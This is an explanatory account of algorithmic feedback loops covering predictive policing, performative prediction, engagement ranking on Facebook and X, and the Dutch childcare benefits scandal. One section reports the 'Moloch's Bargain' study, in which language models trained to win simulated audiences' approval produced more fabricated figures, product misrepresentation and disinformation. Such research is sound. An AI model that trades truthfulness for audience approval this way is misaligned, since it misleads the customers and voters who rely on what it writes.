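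Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with Lum and Isaac's data for the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. The districts started with 609 and 379 balls, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Estimated drug crime would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of patrols sent there moved towards 100%.

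### Equal crime rates and the cure

Even if the two districts have the same crime rate, chance can give one of them a lasting lead. If each starts with one record, the first discovery gives one district two of the three records and two-thirds of the patrols. There is an even chance that the first three discoveries will all be in the same district, which would then have four of the five records and 80% of the patrols.

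In the long run, the share settles at a random value between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends on the starting counts. If each district starts with one record, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If each starts with ten, the outcome usually lies within about 11 percentage points of an even split. If one district starts with 30 records and the other with ten, the first district's average final share stays at 75%. Nothing in the process corrects the imbalance in the old records, whereas an officer who chose districts by tossing a coin would find out that the rates were equal.

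Crimes that residents report help to steady the process, because the reports come in whether or not a patrol is there. In the example of districts with crime rates of 20% and 30%, suppose that reports and discoveries have equal weight and that reports reflect true crime rates. Under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, B then settles at about 65% of patrols rather than 100%, which is close to the correct share of 60%. If discoveries carry 90% of the weight, B settles at about 84%. A system that doesn't use discoveries has no feedback loop of this kind.

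The proposed cure is to count a discovery for less when a patrol was more likely to be there. In the urn, the officer who finds a crime draws a second ball and adds a new record only if the two colours differ. The chances of adding a record for each district are then

$$\text{A: } x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x) \qquad\qquad \text{B: } (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$$

The factor x(1 − x) is the same for both districts, so new records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. Suppose B gets 70 of 100 patrols. Officers find 21 crimes there and keep 30% of them in the records, or 6.3. The other 30 patrols go to A, where officers find six crimes and keep 70%, or 4.2. B's share of the new records is then 60%, as it should be. Dividing each district's discoveries by its chance of a visit gives the same ratio without discarding any records. Survey statisticians have long used this method when some people are more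 likely than others to be sampled.

Ensign and colleagues applied the filter to PredPol's input data without changing the software. Over 300 simulated years, patrol shares fluctuated noisily around the right value. Without the filter, they varied widely from run to run.

The filter needs every district to have a known, nonzero chance of a visit. If a police force patrols only the 20 highest-ranked squares, the other squares have no chance of a visit, and reweighting cannot recover crimes that no officer was there to find. Reweighting also cannot distinguish a district with more crime from one where officers search people more aggressively. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail once recorded crime rates no longer follow true ones.

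### When retraining settles

Police patrols are one instance of performative prediction, in which a prediction alters the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of it. Its examples include traffic forecasts and the share-price forecasts that drive trading. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. The paper replaces this with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In a version of the urn that uses only the latest round, θ would be B's share of patrols, and D(θ) the mix of crimes that officers record under that split.

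A deployed model's error on the data it brings about is its performative risk:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Here Z is a case drawn from D(θ), and ℓ is again the penalty for a wrong prediction. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces itself:

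$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Retraining a stable model gives back the same model, but that model may not be optimal. Finding the optimal model requires accounting for how a change in θ would change the data, which retraining does not do.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X equals 1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If a developer starts at θ = 0 and keeps retraining, θ goes to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25, which gives the stable model. When X is 1, that model's forecast and the true probability of heads are both 75%.

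The optimal value of θ is 0.33. When X is 1, this model forecasts an 83% chance of heads, but heads come up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its exaggerated forecasts make the coin more predictable. Even this optimum would be a poor goal for a police force, because low prediction error is a proxy, and a city with predictable crime need not have less crime or fairer policing.

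Whether retraining settles at all depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon \,\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. They also need two numbers to describe the penalty. The first, γ, is a minimum for how sharply it curves around its lowest point, and the second, β, limits how fast its slope changes as the data or the parameters change. Repeated retraining then converges to a single stable model if

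$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

In words, a small change to the model must cause a small enough change in the data, and the penalty must rise steeply enough away from the best model. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, the distance falls by a factor of five each time.

If the condition fails, retraining may never reach a stable forecast. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The equivalent in policing would be a district where patrols deter all crime, so the next forecast is low, the patrols leave, and crime comes back.

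Convergence alone does not guarantee a good model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, still treats a stable model as a good approximation of the optimal one under such assumptions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk. This can happen when ε is above γ/2β, which includes cases where retraining is certain to converge. The urn also has a bad stable point. If every patrol goes to B, every discovery comes from B, and retraining on the latest round changes nothing.

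### Five kinds of loop

Patrols can affect more than the police database. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision changes.

| Kind of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
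| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measurements the model uses | A borrower repays a loan and gains a better credit score |
| Outcome | The result the model tries to predict | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | Police record crime only where they patrol |

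The urn represents the feedback loop in a machine learning model. Investigators of welfare fraud face a similar problem, because they find out whether a claim is fraudulent only if they check it. Statisticians call the resulting data selective labels.

Pagan and colleagues also identify adversarial loops, in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision. They cite a model of inspections in which incidents become rarer at sites that inspectors visit and more common at sites they neglect. They class this effect as an individual loop because the inspections change the sites themselves. Patrols that deter burglars would work in much the same way.

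In the urn model, patrols lead to more discoveries, which raise the forecast. But patrols may also deter crimes that victims would otherwise have reported, which lowers it. Pagan and colleagues note that feedback loops can reduce bias as well as entrench it, and that several can operate at once. They think it is more useful to ask where a system ends up than whether its feedback is "positive" or "negative". Reweighting discoveries does not account for deterrence, because a fall in reports may reflect a real fall in crime.

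*Long-Term Risks in ML Systems* describes FairSense, a tool that simulates these interactions before deployment. It generates many possible futures for a system and identifies the design choices and local conditions that matter most. Its results depend on how well its developers have guessed how people will respond.

### What happened in Los Angeles

The strongest field evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received a daily map marked with 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, and were encouraged to spend spare time there. PredPol's algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know which of the two had picked the boxes. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

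*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days and control days. The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests were about the same in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. The paper discloses that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.

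Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to better forecasts, since the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third (8.5% compared with 14.9%). Dividing arrests by recorded crime is reasonable if recorded crime does not depend on patrols, but if patrols add to the record, it hides part of their effect.

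The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not quickly change the racial mix of arrests, but it is weak evidence about a runaway loop. The algorithm learned mainly from crimes that victims had reported, so the urn model in its purest form did not apply. The trial also did not keep the two methods' records apart. Incidents recorded on algorithm days went into the same police database that analysts could consult the next morning, so any slow distortion would have affected both arms. The analysts may also have shared the old biases, and the study could not tell whether the arrests in both arms were already unfair.

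Brantingham and colleagues limited their finding in a similar way. They thought the result might hold elsewhere with the same data and methods, but that there could be reason for pessimism if the software used data on arrests or on offences that police can choose whether to pursue. Oakland's drug records were data of this kind. On this point, the company's founders and its critics disagreed less than their argument suggests.

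The evidence that the software reduced crime is less settled than official summaries imply. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such programmes, describes a significant 7.4% reduction compared with patrols that followed analysts' maps. But Brantingham and colleagues reported 7.4% as the drop associated with the algorithm's patrols alone, alongside a 3.5% drop for the analysts' patrols. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

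A proper test for a runaway feedback loop would assign whole areas to different methods of allocating patrols for several years and keep their records separate. It would also send some patrols to randomly chosen places, so that researchers could see what the forecasts missed.

### Plainfield and the British forces

The Markup's study tested the accuracy of Geolitica's software in Plainfield, New Jersey. Between February and December 2018, the software made 23,760 predictions, and officers visited the predicted area during the predicted period only 129 times. Police officials said even those visits were coincidences, because the department rarely if ever used the software to direct patrols.

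This made the town unusually useful for judging the forecasts, since patrols could hardly have deterred the predicted crimes. Of 5,722 unvisited predictions of robbery or aggravated assault, 0.6% matched a reported crime. For burglary, the figure was 0.1%. These rates were bound to be low, because the software made about 80 predictions a day in a town that recorded roughly one relevant crime a day. Even if each of the 336 crimes had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of those crimes that the software anticipated, which was 10%, or 34 crimes.

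The Plainfield case shows that buying the software may change very little. It cannot show a runaway loop, because a loop requires officers to follow the forecasts. The Markup had earlier investigated 38 jurisdictions and found that Geolitica's software disproportionately sent officers to poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. But in the 11 departments that shared arrest data, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. This is evidence against a strong short-term effect on arrests, but it doesn't rule out an effect on stops and searches. Geolitica announced that it would close at the end of 2023, and another company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers.

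More recent British evidence also covers other kinds of software. Amin (2026) reported in *Revealed* that five police forces in the East Midlands are leaving a data pilot with the American company Palantir, but the pilot did not forecast where to patrol. Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, tried to predict burglary, missing persons, domestic abuse and other risks. *Predictive Policing*, a German article on an investigation by Liberty Investigates and WIRED, reports that the force built at least 23 models. The auditing firm Eticas found consistently low accuracy. One burglary model's accuracy stayed below 10% for three years, and an app for managing offenders correctly identified only one actual offender in three.

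A feedback loop could explain the poor accuracy, but there are simpler explanations. When the force tried to extend its system across five local authorities, it could not secure data-sharing agreements, so it lost Bristol's social data and was left with mostly police records. The models would then have depended more on what officers chose to record, which is when the feedback in the urn model is most harmful. The auditors could not check this because nobody could find the source code or the list of variables.

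## Engagement ranking and competition for attention on social media

People who write for social media can see which posts do well, and many of them adjust what they write accordingly. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to encourage conversation between friends, and over the next year or so publishers and political parties told the company that the new ranking rewarded anger. Later experiments found that ranking affects what people see and how they feel while reading. Its effect on their political views is smaller and harder to measure.

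### How a feed ranks posts

Early social media feeds listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most large platforms now use engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to react to them. In April 2023, for example, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, including retweeting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

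A typical system multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight and adds up the results. The score of post p for user u is

$$\text{score}(u,p) = \sum_k w_k \, P(u \text{ takes action } k \text{ on } p)$$

A model learns the probabilities from users' past behaviour, much as a spam filter learns from labelled emails. People at the company choose the weights $w_k$.

Suppose the software has to choose between a friend's photo of a new puppy and an article attacking a political party. The table gives invented predictions for one user.

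| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a reshare | Score if all weights are 1 | Score if comments and reshares weigh 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy photo | 30% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.325 | 1.05 |
| Political attack | 8% | 6% | 2% | 0.16 | 2.48 |

With equal weights, the photo scores twice as much as the article. If a comment or a reshare counts for 4 likes, both posts score 0.40. Above that weight the article ranks first, and at 30 likes it scores far higher, although neither the posts nor the user's tastes have changed. The formula also counts a comment the same whether the user congratulates the author or insults him, so engagement is at best a proxy for what users value.

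### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, found that the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Nobody at the company quite knew the cause, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

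The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

The change met Facebook's business needs. People spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 found that comments were falling more slowly and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. KEYT, an American television station, reported that an internal note from November 2019 also credited the measure with quickly helping engagement.

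In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said that the quality of their feeds had dropped. Facebook's researchers found that posts from close friends were more trustworthy and meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But they concluded that the harm from the ranking's heavy emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit, because false, toxic and violent posts were unusually common among reshares.

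Publishers noticed the new incentives too. That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of the site's successes was a list of things that almost all white people were supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it, while posts about animals and self-care struggled.

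In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Goodhart's law fits this case better than it fits the hospital algorithm, because here people changed what they produced to score well.

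These accounts came from interested parties. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own hostile messages. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, before the ranking changed. Still, political parties in several countries described the same pressure, and their accounts matched what Facebook's data scientists had found in reshared posts.

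### Why the measure survived

Facebook's data scientists proposed several remedies. The most important was to reduce a part of the score that promoted a post if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that doing this for civic and health posts helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those posts in the spring of 2020. When the team asked to extend it, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, according to a memo by the team's leader, added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook had presented MSI two years earlier as a way to improve users' well-being, and was now prepared to reject a change meant to help users if it lowered MSI too much.

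Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that a dedicated team worked to limit the damage. Andy Stone, a spokesman, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In August 2021 the company announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

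Competition kept the measure in place at two levels. Publishers compete for a limited number of places at the top of a feed. Suppose two newspapers write calm posts that score 1.05, and each gets 500 of a reader group's 1,000 views. If one switches to political attacks that score 2.48, it could take all 1,000 views, and the other would have to do the same to win its 500 back. Both papers would then have the same audience as before, but readers would see more political attacks. If only one paper went back to calm posts, it would lose its readers to the other.

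The evidence about competition between platforms is less direct. Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020 by selling its users' attention to advertisers, and its staff clearly feared losing those users. But Hagey and Horwitz do not identify a rival whose gains led it to pursue engagement, and even a monopolist that sold advertising would want engagement.

A better reason to call the problem structural is that other companies made much the same choice. Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and TikTok reportedly predicted how long users would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that some Facebook and Instagram users who were moved to a newest-first feed during the 2020 US election spent substantially less time on the platforms. A company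 that gave up engagement ranking alone would probably lose users' time to its rivals, which is an argument for duties that bind all large platforms at once, like those in the EU's Digital Services Act.

### What users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 to test whether time spent on a platform means that people enjoy it. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read all of these tweets in random order. They judged each tweet's tone, described how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

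The table shows how the tweets the algorithm chose differed from the newest tweets. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings of the newest tweets varied. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger that authors expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
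| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they preferred the newest political tweets to the political tweets it chose. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. The political tweets that held people's attention were therefore not the ones they said they wanted. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and it covers only one point in time.

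Ranking by what users say they want can show them less from the other political side. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets this way, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A version that broke ties between equally popular tweets by favouring the less hostile ones avoided this. However, the team had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had already picked half of them.

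Better measures may not always hurt a platform's business. In the audit's journal version, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe a workshop with 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can help retain users. Many platforms already do this to some extent, but survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, so engagement still dominates ranking.

### Experiments on political attitudes

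An angrier feed does not necessarily make people lastingly angrier. The strongest evidence comes from three experiments that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 election. In one, Guess and colleagues found that showing users the newest posts first increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and reduced uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, they detected no change in users' polarisation or political attitudes.

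Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs, summarised a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. This supports both sides of the argument inside Facebook, since reshares carried much of the bad material and much of the engagement. But again the users' attitudes did not measurably change.

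In the third experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed Facebook users less content from politically like-minded sources and also found no significant effect on polarisation (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). In all three experiments, the estimated effect on affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party) was below 0.03 standard deviations. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people would soon become less polarised if they switched off the algorithm.

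Two later experiments on X did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the amount of hostile content directly instead of replacing the whole ranking. In the summer of 2024, they had 1,256 users install a browser extension that sent their feeds to a language model. The model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down for some users and adding more of them for others.

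Users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and users who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change in American society. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates extended close to zero, and the effects on anger and sadness appeared only while people were using the feed.

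The experiment found no statistically significant loss of engagement, but it was not precise enough to show that the trade-off Facebook feared was small. Users liked 4.15% of posts in the group with less hostile content and 4.96% in its control group. If that difference were real, it would be a fall of about 16%, which would matter to a platform.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found evidence that switching an algorithm off might do little. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had been using the newest-first feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative in some of their views. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime,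 and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on users who already had it.

The algorithm showed people more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer by news outlets, whose share was 11%, compared with 27% in the newest-first feed. After switching it on, people followed more conservative activists, so even their newest-first feeds would have contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts. Meta's experiments mostly studied removing an algorithm that may already have shaped whom people followed.

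Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the newest-first feed already differed in ways the survey did not measure. The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. The study found no effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation, so it is evidence that a feed can influence opinions, but not that it sets people against each other.

### What an experiment on individuals leaves out

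All of these experiments compared people who were using the same platform at the same time. Milli and colleagues point out that such a comparison misses any effect that ranking has on what people write. Suppose that user i's hostility towards the other party is

$$h_i = \alpha + \beta T_i + \gamma S$$

where $T_i$ is 1 if the user's feed has engagement ranking and 0 if it doesn't, and S is the share of posts on the platform that are hostile. S is the same for both groups in the experiment, so the difference between them is β. If the platform stopped using engagement ranking altogether, hostility would fall by β + γΔS, where ΔS is the amount of hostile posting that the ranking causes.

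For example, if the Polish party makes 80% of its posts negative because Facebook's ranking rewards negativity, its supporters will see negative posts even in a newest-first feed. An experiment that moved some supporters to that feed might find no difference, even though the party's change of tone affected all of them.

This does not show that ranking did harm, because γΔS could be zero, or negative if readers tire of hostile posts and avoid them. If a null result counts as a sign of hidden effects and a positive result counts as confirmation, no result can refute the theory. Researchers need separate evidence for the missing term. They could count hostile posts by the same publishers before and after a ranking change, and compare the counts with those from a platform that did not change its ranking.

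Some evidence suggests that ranking has a limited effect on partisan hostility. Piccardi and colleagues cut users' exposure to hostile posts by about 91% for a week, and feelings towards the other party warmed by only two degrees on a 100-degree scale. Years of exposure could have a larger effect. Boxell and colleagues found in 2017 that American polarisation had recently grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. Ranking may have made partisan hostility worse, but it is unlikely to be the main cause.

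### Language models that compete for an audience

Researchers can conveniently use a language model as a stand-in for a publisher, because they can train it to please an audience and then inspect everything it writes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama. They instructed the models to stay truthful and had them write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

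A model wrote two versions of a message about each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies, picked the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winner. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o compared new messages with the original descriptions to check for deception.

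The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained model no better than the original. Deception means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and producing disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
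| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, a news story reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model wrote that there had been 80. In another, the model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material. The largest increase in deception was for Qwen on social media, where deceptive posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, a relative increase of 189%. Llama's posts on the same task became less deceptive even as they became more popular.

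Some of the headline figures are weaker than they look. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models and training methods. Llama made the 4.9% gain, while the increase in disinformation came from Qwen, trained with a method that raised its vote share by only 2.4 points. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama's marketing pitches. GPT-4o checked those pitches three times, and in two of the runs it found the same rate of deception before and after training.

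El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education and income instead of by biographies. The trained models again won more often. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric in elections by 19%, but election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou count populism as a harm, though they concede that it can reflect genuine public sentiment. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would also make the results easier to interpret, since further training of any kind can change how truthful a model is.

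The models' gains carried over to real people in the one case that El and Zou tested. Participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to its win rate with the simulated customers. But the participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. They didn't spend money or receive the product. A real customer can look up a claim, return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that audiences with outside knowledge might punish fabrication, and that a simulated audience may favour writing that resembles its own.

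They also point to a setting where a simulated audience would be more realistic. If people let AI assistants do their shopping, sellers will train their models to persuade other models. Whether sellers profit from lying will then depend on how well the assistants check their claims.

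## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as benefit fraudsters. Competition cannot explain this, because the authority has no rivals. It used a model to choose which applications to check, and the model counted a lack of Dutch citizenship against the applicant. Most of the damage came after the check, because the authority could demand a family's whole benefit back over a missing signature. Officials, judges and ministers all had chances to intervene but took years to do so.

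### How a small error became a large debt

The Netherlands set up its childcare benefit in 2005. Parents who live there legally and work or study can claim back part of what they pay a registered day-care centre, from 33.3% of the cost for high-income families to up to 96% for low-income families. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so even careful parents may have to return some of the money.

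Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs what happened from parliamentary papers and a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. Benefit fraud had been a prominent political subject since the 1980s, and successive governments tightened enforcement. From 2011 the government moved towards harsher and more automated checks on childcare benefits, with little room for individual circumstances. In 2013 the national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, objected that there was less fraud than the government claimed. Fraud involving the basic state pension, for example, came to 0.0001% of payments.

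If a parent had not signed the day-care contract, or had paid her own share of the fees late or incompletely, the authority could reclaim everything she had received and stop her future benefits. Suppose a low-income parent's day care cost €8,000 a year, of which she received €7,680 in benefits and owed €320 herself. If she paid only €220 of her share, the authority could reclaim the full €7,680.

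An official could also mark her as a fraudster, however small the error. The authority then automatically added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if she had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total. Nobody checked whether she had acted deliberately. With that label, she could no longer repay in instalments.

A high-income parent with the same day-care bill would have received €2,664, so a demand for full repayment would have stayed under the €3,000 threshold. According to Amnesty International, the authority used this threshold solely to process thousands of requests to repay in instalments more quickly. The authority was using the size of a debt as a proxy for guilt, which was a bad proxy because poorer families receive more benefit. A single parent with two children and a full-time job at the minimum wage could receive more than €3,000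 in one month.

### The risk classification model

In 2013 the tax authority began using an automated decision system known as the risk classification model. Its developers had identified several dozen risk factors by comparing past applications that officials had classified as correct or incorrect. An application's risk score was the total of the points it received for each factor it met, with one or more points per factor depending on the factor's weight. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent those with the highest scores to an official for review, and the authority immediately suspended those parents' payments. Part of the system was self-learning, meaning it could adjust itself in response to new cases without a programmer.

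One of the risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Two applications that differed only in citizenship would therefore get different scores, and near the cut-off that difference could decide which parent lost payments.

Training on past cases can also create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose 1,000 citizens and 1,000 non-citizens apply, and 10% of each group make an error. If officials check a random 10% of the citizens and a random 40% of the non-citizens, they will find about ten errors among citizens and 40 among non-citizens. If the developers then count every unchecked application as correct, the model will rate non-citizens as four times as likely to make errors. This problem, known as selective labels, also affects police records. How far it affected the Dutch model depends on how officials had chosen the earlier cases.

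Those choices are somewhat worrying because officials also searched for suspects by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

The Dutch government disputed parts of Amnesty International's analysis. It argued that recording whether someone was a citizen did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because the answer changed the person's score. The government also pointed out that the Data Protection Authority had not established that officials ended anyone's benefits because of nationality after the model had selected them. Amnesty International replied that it had never claimed this. It objected to the selection itself, which exposed non-citizens to more checks and their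 possible consequences.

Only legal residents qualify for the benefit, so non-citizens had an extra condition to meet and could get one more thing wrong. That would be a better defence of considering nationality, and Amnesty International accepts that a state may sometimes do so when deciding who is entitled to a benefit. But the tax authority could have checked residence status directly, and citizenship has no obvious bearing on whether a parent signed a contract or paid her share of the fees.

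### Why nobody stopped it

To justify its new data-driven methods, the tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the methods' cost. Money recovered became a proxy for fraud prevented, even though a euro taken from an honest parent counted as much as one taken from a criminal. The strict repayment rule made the target much easier to reach. Suppose a fraud team costs €1 million a year. It would need 10,000 cases to break even if it could reclaim only the €100 that the parent in the example had underpaid, but only 131 if it could reclaim the full €7,680. Such a team also has a financial reason not to look for its own mistakes, because correcting them reduces the amount it has recovered.

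The officials who reviewed applications could have acted as a check on the model, but they saw only that a score was high, not why, so they could not judge whether the suspicion made sense. This left them to search the file for something wrong, and under the strict rule almost any fault was enough.

The authority asked parents for more evidence but consistently refused to explain which information it considered false or which document was missing, so parents could not fix problems such as a missing signature. In the files, an honest parent who sent the wrong papers would have looked much like a dishonest one who had nothing to send. If officials recorded such cases as incorrect applications, they would also have become training examples for the model.

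Parents could go to court, but for years that seldom helped. The Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the government, read the law as requiring parents to repay the whole benefit if they could not account for all their childcare costs. It abandoned that reading only in October 2019.

By then many parents could no longer appeal their repayment decisions, and Dutch civil courts normally have to treat unappealable decisions as lawful. Engwirda (2025) describes two civil cases in which parents nevertheless sued the state for damages, one over decisions for the years 2008 to 2015 and the other over decisions for 2009 to 2011. The parents won both cases in April 2023, in the district courts of Overijssel and Rotterdam. The law firm Jaeger (2023) explains that the authority had acted unlawfully because it had not given enough weight to what repayment would do to the parents.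 This breached the principle of proportionality, which requires the burden of a decision to be reasonable in relation to its purpose.

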